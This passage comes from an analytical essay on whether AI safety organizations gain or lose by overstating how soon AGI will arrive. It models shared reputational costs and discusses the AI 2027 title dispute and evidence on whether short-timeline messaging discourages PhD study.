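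If we believe his answer, he isn't exaggerating, and his published probabilities give us some reason to believe it. But his answer also makes the reply irrelevant to him, because he thinks that by the time donors might laugh at him, either a catastrophe will have happened or AI will have changed the world so much that his nonprofit's reputation won't matter.

The reply doesn't work as a general defence, because it applies only to organizations that are deliberately misleading people. An organization that privately expects AGI much later than it says has a lot to lose by exaggerating, but one that believes its own forecast isn't exaggerating and has few long-run interests to protect. Most critics, including Taylor, don't think deliberate deception is the main problem.

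Bets have a similar problem. Vasco Grilo, who commented on Elmore's post, offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines. He acknowledged that such bets don't work for people who are certain that doom or utopia will follow soon after AGI, because money would have little value to them afterwards. He considered that view extreme and said it reminded him of religious beliefs that nobody can bet on or disprove.

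Most forecasters are less certain than that. Kokotajlo gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2028, which leaves half of his probability for later years, when his reputation would still matter. But partial belief still weakens the deterrent for someone tempted to overstate her confidence. If she privately gives a probability p to AGI arriving before the penalty begins, and nothing afterwards would matter to her if it did, she multiplies the loss by 1 − p. With the figures used above and d at 0.85, an alarm that isn't worthwhile for her at p = 0 becomes worthwhile once p passes 37%. A director who thinks there is a 40% chance of AGI within three years, and tells donors it is nearly certain, is exaggerating by any reasonable standard, but it would be worthwhile by her own calculation. At d = 0.95, p would have to exceed 83%, so patience still helps to deter exaggeration.

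The director might also have a respectable reason to give the near future extra weight. When Ord's essay for Forethought appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader agreed with many of his points but still thought that most people should focus on short timelines. The reader argued that work aimed at an early AGI has more influence because fewer people are doing it and because less will have changed by then, so it is easier to know what to aim at. The reader also thought that an early AGI would be riskier and that people think more clearly about events close at hand. If the director counts an early arrival three times as heavily as a late one, she will make decisions as though her 40% chance of an early AGI were 67%. This is a sensible way to choose research projects, but it also means that she gives less weight to damage the organization would suffer in the 2030s, even though she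 thinks AGI probably won't come that soon.

The threat of later damage also cannot deter organizations from exaggerating unknowingly, which could happen through motivated reasoning or because people who already expected short timelines were more likely to join the field.

Defenders could reply, without depending on anyone's calculations, that organizations with bad forecasts may eventually lose their donors and close, while those with better forecasts survive. Over a long enough period, this would correct sincere mistakes too. But during the first T years, the alarmed organizations are the ones growing. They hire more people, train more newcomers and advise more funders, and by the time their date passes they may make up much of the field. For bad forecasters to lose funding, donors must also notice which group made which prediction and take their money elsewhere. Short-timeline forecasts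 have been prominent for only a few years, so there has hardly been time for this to happen.

### What organizations actually do

If the reply is right, organizations that expect to exist in the 2030s should be careful not to overstate how near AGI is. A proper check would compare their public statements with what their staff privately expect, using anonymous surveys, for example. Without that data, we can compare organizations that avoid dates with organizations that publish them.

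Avoiding dates is weak evidence that an organization is restrained about how near it says AGI is. PauseAI US looks cautious because its leader, Elmore, declines to endorse any timeline, but she has also said that the risk was already "too close" and that, in her opinion, AI had basically reached AGI. A warning without a date can be just as urgent as one with a date, and it can't be proved wrong when a given year passes. In the model's terms, an organization that never names a year collects g and may never reach the end of T. Someone who wanted to exaggerate and escape the consequences would therefore avoid dates. There is no sign that Elmore had that in mind, and she gave other reasons for leaving them out.

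There is a little evidence of caution from earlier years. Gooen recalled a time when few people felt free to promote AI safety in public, because it was so easy to do badly. People who weren't close to the circle around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early safety organization, were often discouraged from hosting big events. He also thought in 2025 that the community published research on short timelines but did little to market them. This is roughly how people behave when they are protecting a long-term reputation, although he didn't say that they feared failed predictions.

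80,000 Hours publishes forecasts and also gives advice that assumes they may be wrong. In the discussion of Elmore's post, Todd said his articles were for the wider world, most of which hadn't heard the arguments for short timelines. He agreed with Elmore that people shouldn't change their plans from month to month. He also thought many people should be on career paths that build up their influence into the 2030s, even at the risk of being too late, because they might end up with around ten times as much influence. A recruiter who cared only about filling jobs this year would have no reason to give that advice. It suggests Todd was thinking about the long run, but someone who was unsure when AGI will arrive would give the same advice without any fear for the organization's future.

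The AI Futures Project took the largest risk by putting a year in the title of its best-known work. Kokotajlo has recalled being persuaded in discussions that "27" belonged there. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two endings partly because a single one might have made them seem more confident than they were. He also knew that including very strange events would give critics more to attack. He acknowledged that vague claims are more likely to turn out true, but thought specific ones were more useful because readers could say where they disagreed. Outsiders could start checking some of the specific claims well before 2027. For instance, the scenario had AI speeding up software progress by half by early 2026.

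The authors were less careful about the date itself. They left it at 2027 after Kokotajlo's median had moved later, partly to avoid rewriting. If they had been very worried about their reputation at the end of 2027, the rewriting would have seemed worth doing. They may have thought the year was defensible because it was still close to the most likely one. Lifland also said that people find a concrete scenario more pressing than an abstract argument, and that reaching a wide audience was one reason for writing theirs.

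## The objection that other people pay for the damage

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors risked other people's credibility as well as their own when they put a year in the title of *AI 2027*. If 2027 passes without the scenario coming true, a senator who remembers it may be less willing to meet anyone who warns about AI, including people who thought the date was wrong. The defence of safety organizations leaves this out, because its third step is that the organization that exaggerates will suffer the harm itself.

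Critics can therefore accept every harm the defenders list and still deny that short-timeline messaging works against the organizations' own long-run interests. An organization has little reason to hold back when the harm falls on others, however large it is.

### Who might pay

The student deciding about a doctorate could lose a great deal. Suppose 20 organizations might have wanted to hire her in 2033, and one of them talks her out of the degree. She loses the degree for certain, but that organization loses little on average, because it had about a one in 20 chance of employing her.

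An employee who expects AGI in three years may work evenings and weekends and put off having children. If she burns out in the second year, her employer loses her experience but can replace her with one of the applicants the same message attracted.

Other safety organizations approach the same donors, officials and journalists. When one group's predicted date turns out to be wrong, a more careful group may lose a grant or a meeting over a claim it never made. The wider effort to prevent an AI catastrophe may lose its audience just as the danger becomes real. Governments may also use up taxpayers' money and political will on an emergency that doesn't come when they expect it, while other problems go unaddressed.

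Other people also bear the harm when an organization's timelines are too long. If a cautious group tells the student to take her time and AGI arrives in 2029, she will have spent the decisive years on coursework, and the group won't compensate her. So the objection removes one reason to think that organizations don't exaggerate, but it doesn't prove that they do. Because other people bear the harm, what organizations say depends more on what brings them money and approval now.

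### Shared credibility

When many herders graze cattle on common land, the owner of an extra cow keeps all the milk, but all the herders share the damage to the grass. In 1968 Garrett Hardin called the result the tragedy of the commons. Later researchers argued that companies can share a "reputation commons" when outsiders judge one firm by what another has done.

In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King measured how accidents in the American chemical industry affected firms that were not at fault. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. Barnett and King studied 92 other accidents from 1980 to 2000, tracking the share prices of firms not at fault over the five days after each one. The average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value before Bhopal and about 1.1% in the five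 years after it.

Across the whole period, the firms that had the accidents lost about 1% on average. A rough comparison suggests that after Bhopal, an accident hurt each neighbouring firm about as much as accidents usually hurt the firm responsible. Since there were many neighbours, the firm responsible bore only a small part of the total loss.

Some of that spillover was reasonable, because chemical firms use similar processes and an accident at one firm is evidence about the others. Forecasts can be connected in a similar way. The AI Futures Project relied heavily on METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic, so if the project's forecast fails badly, people should trust METR's method a little less. But that failure would give them no reason to distrust PauseAI US, whose leader never endorsed a date.

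Tirole (1993), in *A Theory of Collective Reputations*, explained why groups have reputations. Outsiders see an individual's record only imperfectly, so they fill the gaps with what they know about the group. The group's reputation wouldn't matter if outsiders could see every record perfectly, and no member would have a reason to protect it if they couldn't see individual records at all.

In his model, outsiders decide how far to trust each person they deal with. They can offer a valuable task that goes badly if the person cheats, or a safer task that is worth less. A minister who hears a warning from a safety group can similarly act on it or just thank the group politely.

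Tirole found that a temporary lapse can permanently damage a group's reputation. If many members cheat once because the rewards for cheating briefly rise, outsiders become suspicious of everyone, including newcomers who can't prove their records are clean. Honesty then earns the newcomers so little that they cheat too. In his example, a short crackdown doesn't repair the damage, though he didn't prove this in general.

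If safety organizations work this way, officials could distrust a group founded in 2029 because of the failed dates of 2027, and the group would then have less to lose by exaggerating. But the comparison is unfair to forecasters in one respect, because Tirole's cheats know they are cheating and try to hide it, whereas forecasters publish their dates and usually believe them.

The damage may also depend little on the size of the group that causes it. *Weak Links and the Management of Reputational Interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine companies, argues that an industry's reputation is increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning that its level depends on the worst contributor. If public trust in AI safety works the same way, one small group's reckless forecast could undo the work of ten careful groups, but nobody appears to have tested whether it does.

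### When the sender bears only a share of the loss

The model in the previous section can take account of this. Keep the temporary gain g, the permanent loss l, the delay T and the yearly weight d, and let s be the share of the loss that returns to the organization that sent the alarm. Then alarm pays when

g(1 − d^T) > s·l·d^T

The earlier table assumed that s was 1. At d = 0.95 the gain was 0.043 and the loss 0.257, so alarm left the sender worse off. If ten organizations split that loss evenly, s is 0.1 and the sender loses only 0.026, so alarm leaves it better off. The other nine bear the remaining 0.231.

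| d | Alarm pays if the sender's share is below | Smallest even split at which alarm pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3% | 33 organizations |
| 0.95 | 17% | 7 organizations |
| 0.90 | 37% | 3 organizations |
| 0.85 | 63% | 2 organizations |

Patience is therefore much weaker protection against exaggeration than it seemed. At d = 0.95, an organization wouldn't exaggerate if it bore all the damage itself, but it would if it shared the damage with six other organizations.

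If all ten organizations sound the alarm, each bears a tenth of ten losses, or one full loss, so all of them are worse off than if none had done it. But as in the herders' problem, each is about a third of a year's income better off joining in than staying out, whatever the others do.

A fall in trust would hurt some organizations more than others. One that receives 40% of the field's money would lose far more than a newcomer with three employees, so it has more reason to be careful. A funder that supports half the field may have more to lose from a grantee's exaggeration than the grantee does.

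The model also leaves out two harms. The student's lost doctorate doesn't reduce any organization's income, so it isn't part of l. And if donors have fixed budgets, some of the money that an alarm brings in would otherwise have gone to groups that gave more cautious dates. Those groups would lose this money even if the alarm later turned out to be justified.

### The complaint about the title of *AI 2027*

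Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made a similar accusation against the *AI 2027* team. In the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) recalled shaking his head at the title *AI 2027*. He thought the team was giving up credibility in 2027 for short-term gains "at the expense of more cooperative actors". He seems to have meant people who avoid naming years, which he had long urged everyone to do.

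Yudkowsky hadn't complained at the time because he expected an objection to have no effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have chosen another title if he had objected. Yudkowsky noted this as a possible error of his. Another member of the team then invited comments on the name of its next scenario. Many people in the field know each other, and one email might have changed the title, but nobody was responsible for sending it.

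Another participant doubted that the title would do anyone much harm. He argued that if AI is plainly extraordinary by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the year against the team, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. Someone else argued that people who believe in short timelines should say so loudly, both to get others to treat the problem as urgent and to be able to admit they were wrong if the date passes.

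Yudkowsky has also put the field's shared credibility at risk. A critic in the same discussion pointed out that in 2017 he made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. In December 2022 he wrote that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. If both dates pass safely, skeptics will probably cite these claims against people who never made them.

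### Investors and governments

Several critics think the largest harms fall outside the field. For example, titotal worries that investors will hear only that AGI is near and pay to build it faster.

Ben West had seen little sign of this. He thought people used "short timelines" to mean either that AI companies will increase their revenue a hundredfold in five years or that they will be able to impose a totalitarian government on the whole world in that time. He thought few people held the second belief without being frightened by it. The venture capitalists he met mostly held the first, and almost all of their funds were too small to invest in the big labs. He guessed that the largest investors, such as Masayoshi Son of SoftBank, thought they had better information than anything he could publish.

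West's reasons make it doubtful that nonprofits bring much extra money into the race, though he was judging his own work. *AI 2027 Response Followup*, a LessWrong post, raises a broader worry that is harder to dismiss. It argues that nobody can discuss a danger without also making the dangerous thing look valuable, and that those who pursue it keep the profit while most of the risk falls on others. The first claim is close to true of a technology that is dangerous because it is powerful, but it is too strong as a general rule, since warnings about asbestos didn't make people want more of it.

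Governments want power too. Marcus argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* (2026) that people who warned of imminent AGI sped up the race they wanted to slow. He wrote that they gave the AI companies free publicity and helped make them rich on promises the companies hadn't kept. In his account, their warnings carried weight because they were nominally independent of the companies and had influence in Washington, and the White House came to see large language models as critical to the nation's survival.

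Marcus's main example is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Amodei resisted the use of his company's AI for mass surveillance and for autonomous drones with no human in the loop. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, angrily rejected these limits and signed what Marcus calls a weak contract with OpenAI instead. Marcus fears that governments will now use unreliable AI in war, causing thousands or even millions of unnecessary deaths. He also thinks dramatic predictions distract people from present harms such as cybercrime and deepfake pornography, and that nobody may listen when true AGI arrives. He quotes the writer Casey Mock, who complains that those giving the warnings expected officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments and never considered what someone like Hegseth would do with those arguments.

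This could have happened, but Marcus doesn't show that it did. He says only that hype "perhaps" explains part of Hegseth's aggression. Hegseth could have formed the same opinion from the companies' executives, or from military staff who had used the models. To tell how much safety organizations contributed, we would need to know what officials read and whom they believed.

Marcus's argument also doesn't depend on the dates being wrong, although he thinks they are. A government that correctly believed AGI was three years away would want to control it at least as much as one that was mistaken. So if he is right about the effect, saying that AGI is near does harm whether or not the speaker is exaggerating. He doesn't accuse the speakers of greed, either, and says that mostly good intentions brought us here. His argument adds to the charge a possible harm that would take no money from the groups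 that caused it. It might even help them financially, since a more dangerous race gives donors more reason to support safety work.

### What returns to the sender

Defenders have a good answer in Tirole's theory that a group's shared reputation matters only when outsiders can't see who did what. Forecasts usually come with a name and a date. FutureSearch tracks individual forecasters, and Todd published a score of his own predictions. Anyone who works in AI safety can find out that Kokotajlo predicted a date and Elmore declined to give one.

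Most of the public will not check which group made a forecast, and a newspaper reader in 2028 may remember only that "AI safety people" said 2027. So s is probably close to 1 among specialists and much lower among voters and politicians. A group funded by specialists' grants therefore has more to lose if its own forecast fails than one that relies on press coverage and small donations.

One participant in another LessWrong discussion wished that a prominent person would predict long timelines while still warning that superintelligence would be deadly, so that someone would still have credibility if the short-timeline predictions proved wrong. But he wasn't sure credibility worked that way, since it often doesn't seem to elsewhere.

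The chemical industry found a partial remedy after Bhopal, when its trade association created a program called Responsible Care. The program made member firms tell their neighbours about the risks of their plants. Once it was running, the average accident had a negligible effect on other firms' share prices. Barnett and King found that the improvement came from accidents at member firms, which did less harm to the rest of the industry than before. Earlier studies had found that members didn't cut pollution any faster than other firms. Barnett and King suggest that openness explains the improvement, since people learn little from an accident if they already know how likely accidents are.

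Forecasters can do the same by publishing all their probabilities. Kokotajlo gave a 27% chance of AI matching top experts by 2028. Readers who know this will learn little if it doesn't happen, but readers who saw only the title of his scenario will wrongly conclude that he was sure it would.

Defenders can also point out that large funders track their grantees' records. As the model suggests, a funder with many grantees has a strong interest in stopping any one of them from damaging the trust that all of them need. But a funder can misjudge those records. Yudkowsky complained that Open Philanthropy once ran a contest for criticism of its views on AI and gave all the money to essays arguing for longer timelines and lower risk, although its own views later moved the other way. Another commenter there defended the funder, saying that many of its staff had put extra effort into preparing for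 short timelines. If Yudkowsky is right about the contest, at least one large donor was rewarding caution about dates, which would make exaggeration less profitable but would also put a forecaster who was early and correct at a disadvantage.

### Mission, budget and career

The most appealing defence is that a group whose purpose is to reduce risk counts harm to the cause as its own loss. In the model, a director with d at 0.95 whose organization bears a tenth of the loss will refrain from exaggerating as long as harm to the other nine groups matters to her at least 8% as much as harm to her own. Most people who choose such a job surely care more than that. For a less patient director, with d at 0.85, the threshold rises to 59%, which is much harder to meet.

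Some evidence suggests that people in the field do consider harm to others. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that others would conclude that AI was important to get involved with and miss the danger. If the recollection is accurate, they gave up the attention that an early date might have brought them to avoid a harm that would have fallen mainly on other people. But their secrecy also meant that a student planning her career in 2018 couldn't take their beliefs into account.

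Concern for the cause can also be a reason to exaggerate. A director who cares about the mission and not her budget wouldn't exaggerate for money, but she might still overstate the danger to frighten a government into acting in time. She would count the extra chance of a good law as a gain, which the model ignores because no donor pays for it.

It is often hard to tell whether an organization is serving its mission, its budget or its leaders' careers, because the same decision usually suits all three. These interests conflict when the organization learns something unwelcome. For example, if strong evidence showed that AGI was 40 years away, a program that trains people in a few weeks for urgent jobs might serve its mission best by shrinking, but its income would fall and its director might lose her position.

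Yudkowsky says he has twice sharply changed MIRI's public mission. In 2001 he realized that making AI safe might require work, and told the main donor so, though that donor had been paying for a rush to build advanced AI. In the early 2020s he declared that technical safety research wouldn't finish in time, and MIRI mostly turned to warning the world. He has also said a donor once gave him cryptocurrency, partly so that he would feel freer to say what he thought or change his mind. This is his own account, but it suggests that a leader can put the mission ahead of the budget, and that savings make this easier.

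Few directors have that kind of cushion, and even one who puts the mission first may not take all the harm into account. Her purpose is to reduce the risk from AI, so she has a reason to regret losing a researcher, but the student's career matters to that purpose only as far as it helps. If she sincerely expects AGI before 2032, she may think the student will do more good by skipping the doctorate, and if she is wrong, the student will be the one without it.

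## Whether short timelines reduce the supply of PhD researchers

If the AI safety field convinces a student that AGI is a year or two away, she may never become the researcher a safety organization might want to hire in 2033. The field's defenders cite this as one reason it would be foolish to exaggerate. Their argument requires that belief in short timelines does keep people out of PhDs, and that the organizations spreading the message would notice the shortage.

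Short-timeline messaging could plausibly discourage people from doing PhDs. A doctorate takes three to seven years depending on the country, according to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who started one on AI safety in Germany and quit. A person who expects AI to be doing the research by 2028 will see little point in a qualification she can't finish until 2032. She may also lose interest in academic habits such as writing papers. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that people who expect AGI to take off within two years might think, "We can't be standing around writing."

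Short-timeline messaging can also lead people to choose a PhD. One person who talks to many aspiring safety researchers has heard some of them say they are choosing a PhD because they would have almost no impact if AGI came soon, and a PhD would help them have an impact if it came later.

### The chance of graduating first

Suppose a student starts a five-year doctorate in January 2027. Assume that AGI has the same chance of arriving in every year, provided it hasn't arrived already. If the median date is m years away, half the probability is left after m years, a quarter after 2m years, and so on. The chance that she graduates before AGI arrives is therefore

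P = 0.5^(5/m)

With a median of mid-2028, m is 1.5 and P is about 10%. A median of late 2032 gives about 55%, and a median of 2050 gives about 86%.

Whether the degree is worth doing also depends on how much it improves her research. Suppose her alternative is a research job she could start now, and that only work done before AGI counts. Under the constant-chance assumption, and ignoring retirement, P is also the share of her expected working time that comes after graduation. So if her work as a doctoral student counts for nothing, the degree has to make her at least 1/P times as productive to be worthwhile. The last column assumes instead that she does half as much useful work during the doctorate as she would have in the job.

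| Median date | Chance of graduating first | Improvement needed if doctoral work counts for nothing | Improvement needed if it counts for half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2028 | 10% | 10 times | 5.5 times |
| Late 2032 | 55% | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 2050 | 86% | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

In one online discussion of doctorates, a participant thought it plausible that a PhD could triple the quality of someone's research, because a few researchers produce most of the value. If that is right, the degree is a good choice with a median AGI forecast of 2032 and a bad one with a median of 2028, but moving the median from 2032 to 2050 makes little difference. A message that AGI is "probably within ten years" should therefore hardly affect a prospective student's decision, but a message that it is coming next year should change it.

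The published medians in the table refer to different events. Kokotajlo's April 2026 median of mid-2028 was for the Automated Coder, and a company that no longer needed software engineers might still want people to lead its safety research. The Metaculus forecasters' median has been roughly late 2032, for a version of AGI that has to direct a robot. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't would raise the student's chance of graduating before AGI from 86% to about 89%.

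The constant yearly chance is also a simplification, and it probably makes a doctorate look less worthwhile for her under short medians than it is. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top experts was 2030, but he gave at least a 10% chance that it would come after 2050. A constant yearly chance with the same median would leave about 2%. Forecasts with early medians usually have long tails, and a doctorate is worthwhile if AI arrives late.

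Our own student can't start until the autumn of 2027. If she graduates in the spring of 2033, the three chances fall to about 5%, 47% and 83%.

### Advice for and against the degree

Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, thinks that more of the people who enter the field wanting to become research leads should do doctorates. Research leads come up with research ideas, discard the bad ones and decide what to do when results arrive. He thinks they are among the people the field most lacks, and that becoming one usually takes about five years.

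Gleave's argument is mostly about feedback. Testing a research idea can take six months, so someone working alone learns only about twice a year whether her judgment was good. An experienced supervisor can often tell within a week that an idea is a dead end, and explain why. A doctoral student also has several years of funding and the freedom to try her own ideas, while a research engineer at a company usually carries out someone else's plan. Gleave observes that most research leads at the big industry labs have doctorates. Still, he doesn't think most people in AI safety need a doctorate. He says that engineers learn their trade faster in a good company, and that training as a research lead looks unattractive to anyone who expects transformative AI within five years.

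Another participant in the discussion of Gleave's argument replied that many doctorates teach bad methods and reward obscure writing and sometimes fraud. Gleave agreed that students should avoid supervisors like that, but said that a doctorate teaches basic habits such as running an experiment several times and reporting the uncertainty. He often found these habits missing in the work of safety researchers who had neither done a doctorate nor worked closely with an experienced mentor. He admitted that he couldn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of admissions, since universities select people who are already promising, and some of them would have become research leads without the degree. If most of the benefit comes from selection, talking a promising student out of a doctorate harms the field less than one would conclude from Gleave's argument.

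A careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, speaking for themselves, argued in January 2023 that personal fit should matter much more than timelines in deciding whether to do a PhD. The Metaculus median forecast for AGI was then July 2027, with a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029. Allowing for a 9% chance that AGI by that definition already existed, the adviser estimated that someone who delayed her career by six years would keep about 45% of its value, even if work done after AGI was worthless. The delay would therefore be worthwhile if it made her a little more than twice as effective. The adviser also thought this estimate overstated the loss, because doctoral students do research while they study and people in other jobs also spend their first years learning.

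That example is useful now because the median date is close. Someone who started a five-year doctorate in 2023 and treated July 2027 as a deadline would have expected to finish a year too late.

One critic replied that shorter timelines should still raise the level of personal fit needed to justify a doctorate, so fewer people should do one. Another objected that the calculation valued a year of work equally whenever it happens. The safety field had probably been growing by more than 40% a year, and one more researcher matters less in a large field than in a small one. If we assume that growth of 20% a year reduces the value of her work in proportion, then at a median of late 2032 the improvement she needs rises from 1.4 times to about 2.8 times. That makes the doctorate a close call even for someone who believes it would triple the quality of her research.

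*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* mentions short timelines in only one of its six main complaints. The others are that most academic papers have no practical effect, that academics don't know which problems are urgent inside the AI companies, that they have too little computing power, that feedback is slow, and that doctoral students are often unhappy. Contrary to Gleave, the essay says that supervision is often thin, perhaps one meeting a week with someone who isn't an expert in the student's topic. It adds that the heads of Google's and Anthropic's interpretability teams, which study what goes on inside AI models, have no graduate degrees.

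Advice for AI students in general includes similar warnings. *Should You Apply for a PhD in AI (2025-26)?* warns that companies have the computers and data needed for the most advanced work, and that a new model might solve a student's research problem halfway through her degree. Someone who has never heard of AI safety could decide against a doctorate for these reasons. If our student turns one down, even she would find it hard to say how much a forecast influenced her decision.

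She doesn't have to decide this winter, though. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, written in late 2024 for people finishing short safety programs such as MATS, advises even those who doubt they will go to apply. An application takes a few days to a few weeks of work, plus fees of around $80 per university, and she can leave the PhD if she gets a better opportunity, although this may upset her supervisor. If she applies in December 2026, she won't have to start until around September 2027, when she will have a better idea whether the earliest forecasts are holding up. If she doesn't apply and 2027 turns out to be uneventful, she will have to wait until the autumn of 2028 to begin.

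The safety field gives students mixed advice, and some of it encourages them to do doctorates. We can't tell from this how many students read that advice, or whether a headline about 2027 affects them more.

### A student who left MIT

In 2025 Forbes reported on students who had dropped out because of AGI. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* retold the story of one of them, Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023. "I was concerned I might not be alive to graduate because of AGI," she told Forbes. She became a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had no plans to return to MIT.

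The Center seems to have benefited from this. Blair was still posting its AI Safety Newsletter on LessWrong in April 2026, and she also writes a newsletter on machine-learning safety. She doesn't have an MIT degree, which may matter to employers that care about credentials if AGI is far away, but the Center has had her work either way.

Blair's story fits the idea of a displaced cost very well, but there are several reasons not to put much weight on it. She was an undergraduate, so nobody knows whether she would have done a doctorate. She had hoped to meet people at MIT who wanted to make AI safe and was apparently disappointed, which might have led her to leave anyway. She gave fear of dying as her reason, but she could have got that fear from the AI companies, her friends or her own reading rather than from the Center.

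Journalists also look for people who left. A student who read the same forecasts and stayed at MIT doesn't make a story, so even ten cases like Blair's would show only that some students leave because of the forecasts, not what share do.

Forbes also quoted Nikola Jurković, a Harvard alumnus who had belonged to the university's AI safety club. He thought AGI was maybe four years away, and said that if AI will automate someone's career by 2030, each year in college takes a year from that short career. That is a reason to leave university for any job, so safety organizations would gain only some of the people who acted on it.

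### Enrolment and applications

Applications to computing doctorates rose after 2022, as short-timeline forecasts spread. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, part of its annual survey of American and Canadian departments, followed 63 departments over several years. Applications from domestic students rose 44%, from 4,444 in 2022 to 6,419 in 2025, and applications from international students rose 88%. Some of this growth may come from each person applying to more places, since the survey counts applications and not applicants. Even so, the figures show no sign of the general move away from doctorates that we might expect if short-timeline messaging were keeping many people out.

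In the same departments, however, 15% fewer students started computer science doctorates in 2025 than in 2024. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* covers a wider sample of 119 departments, in which the number of new doctoral students in computing fell from 3,419 to 2,982. But rising applications and falling enrolment suggest that universities were offering fewer places or that more students were turning them down, and the first explanation has better support.

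Miller and Smith reported in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations* that 55 major American research universities admitted 15% fewer doctoral students across all subjects for autumn 2026 than for autumn 2025. They blame the federal government for cancelling research grants and slowing new ones, which leaves universities unsure whether they can pay a student for five or six years. Some departments may now admit only students whose funding is already secure, and many universities have paused doctoral admissions completely, turning away qualified applicants in fields including AI.

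Miller and Smith work for the Association of American Universities, which lobbies for research funding, so they have a reason to blame the cuts. But their application figures don't depend on that explanation. Domestic applications rose by 3% while international ones fell by 21%. Fear of AGI would be unlikely to deter only foreign students, whereas tighter immigration policy would.

Visas and pay also affect the decision. A reader of *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* pointed out that a funded doctorate is one of the easiest and cheapest routes to long-term permission to work in the United States. A foreign student may therefore want the degree even if she expects AGI before she finishes it. Someone already earning an industry salary would take a large pay cut to return to university, whatever she thinks about timelines.

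The number of people finishing doctorates is weak evidence so far of whether short timelines deter students. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) found that new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose by 22% from 2022 to 2024, and that all of the growth went into academic jobs. But most of those graduates began their degrees before ChatGPT, when even short timelines meant 10 or 20 years, so their decisions don't show how students respond to a forecast of 2027.

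None of these surveys counts safety doctorates separately, which would hide a drop in safety students. If forecasts of early AGI had deterred 100 safety students in 2025, the loss would equal about 3% of new doctoral students in the wider sample of departments, and the funding cuts would easily hide it. Losing 100 future research leads could still seriously harm a small field. A better test would be to ask students who turned down offers from professors working on AI safety where they went instead and why. Nobody appears to have published such a survey.

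### The shortage of research leads

The safety field seems to lack research leads. Gleave and *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* both say so, and the latter adds that the job market in AI safety is very competitive. The field has many people early in their careers and few who can direct them. These are the impressions of people inside the field, who give no count of unfilled posts.

Recent short-timeline messaging can't have caused the current shortage of research leads. If a research lead takes about five years to train, the leads missing in late 2024, when *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* appeared, would have had to start around 2019. Prominent AI researchers such as Yann LeCun were then telling the public that AGI was far away, and people were probably discouraged from a safety PhD more by the fear of sounding like a crank than by the fear of running out of time.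 Any harm that the forecasts of 2025 and 2026 do to the supply of leads will show up after 2030.

Short-timeline messaging could worsen the imbalance between newcomers and people who can supervise them. It attracts people who want to start work at once, and it makes long training such as a PhD look pointless. The field has short programs for newcomers, but these need supervisors too. Each student who becomes a research lead can later train several others, so if AGI doesn't come, the loss of supervisors grows over time.

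Not every abandoned doctorate is a loss to safety research. In 2025 about 61% of the new American computing PhDs whose jobs were known went to industry, and only some of them would have worked on safety there. A talented engineer might also do more good by joining a research team straight away, as Gleave himself recommends. Safety research loses most when the few who would have become research leads abandon their doctorates, and a general warning about 2027 reaches them along with everyone else.

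### Who loses and when

The field could also lose when a student takes a safety job instead of a doctorate because of who would otherwise fill each place. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* points out that a safety organization that doesn't hire one applicant will usually hire another who also cares about safety, while a university that doesn't admit a safety student may well give the place to somebody with no interest in the subject. If the student takes the job, the organization fills a post it would have filled anyway, perhaps with a slightly better candidate, and the field loses a researcher whom a university would have paid to train. Although it argues against doctorates in general, *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* gives this as one of the good reasons to do one.

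The organization itself would lose very little, assuming as before that it had only a one in 20 chance of employing any particular person it put off. If its message put 50 people off doctorates and one in ten of them would have become a research lead, the field would lose five research leads, but the organization would lose only a quarter of one on average.

That loss also comes late. The Computing Research Association expects the 2025 fall in admissions to reduce the number of doctorates awarded in the early 2030s, and after that the number of applicants for academic and postdoctoral posts. A student who decides against starting a PhD in 2027 will be missing from the supply of researchers in 2032 or 2033. A director who gives each year 85% of the weight of the year before, as in the earlier model, would count a researcher missing in 2033 at about 38% of one missing today, and at less than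 that if she thinks there is a good chance that AGI will have arrived by then.

For now there are more people to hire. Doctorates in computing reached a record in 2025 because the large classes admitted in the early 2020s are finishing. In the departments that reported both years, the number awarded rose from 1,790 to 2,048. A safety organization recruiting this winter can choose among those graduates and people who decided against a five-year PhD. Its warnings about 2027 probably help its recruitment, if they affect it at all.

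The defenders' argument, applied to doctorates, therefore fails for most safety organizations. If AGI is late, discouraging someone from doing a PhD would do real harm, but she would bear most of it herself, and the organization would bear almost none, and not for about six years. She could apply again later, but she would be older and competing for fewer places. Without the degree, some careers, such as becoming a professor, would be closed to her, and she might have less credibility in governance work.

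Professors who run safety research groups in universities would feel the loss immediately. If our student gets a PhD offer in the spring of 2027 and turns it down for a job at a nonprofit, the professor has to find somebody else that year or leave the place empty. This gives the professor, but not the nonprofit, a good reason to tell students that the forecasts are uncertain.

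## Burnout and personal sacrifice among safety staff

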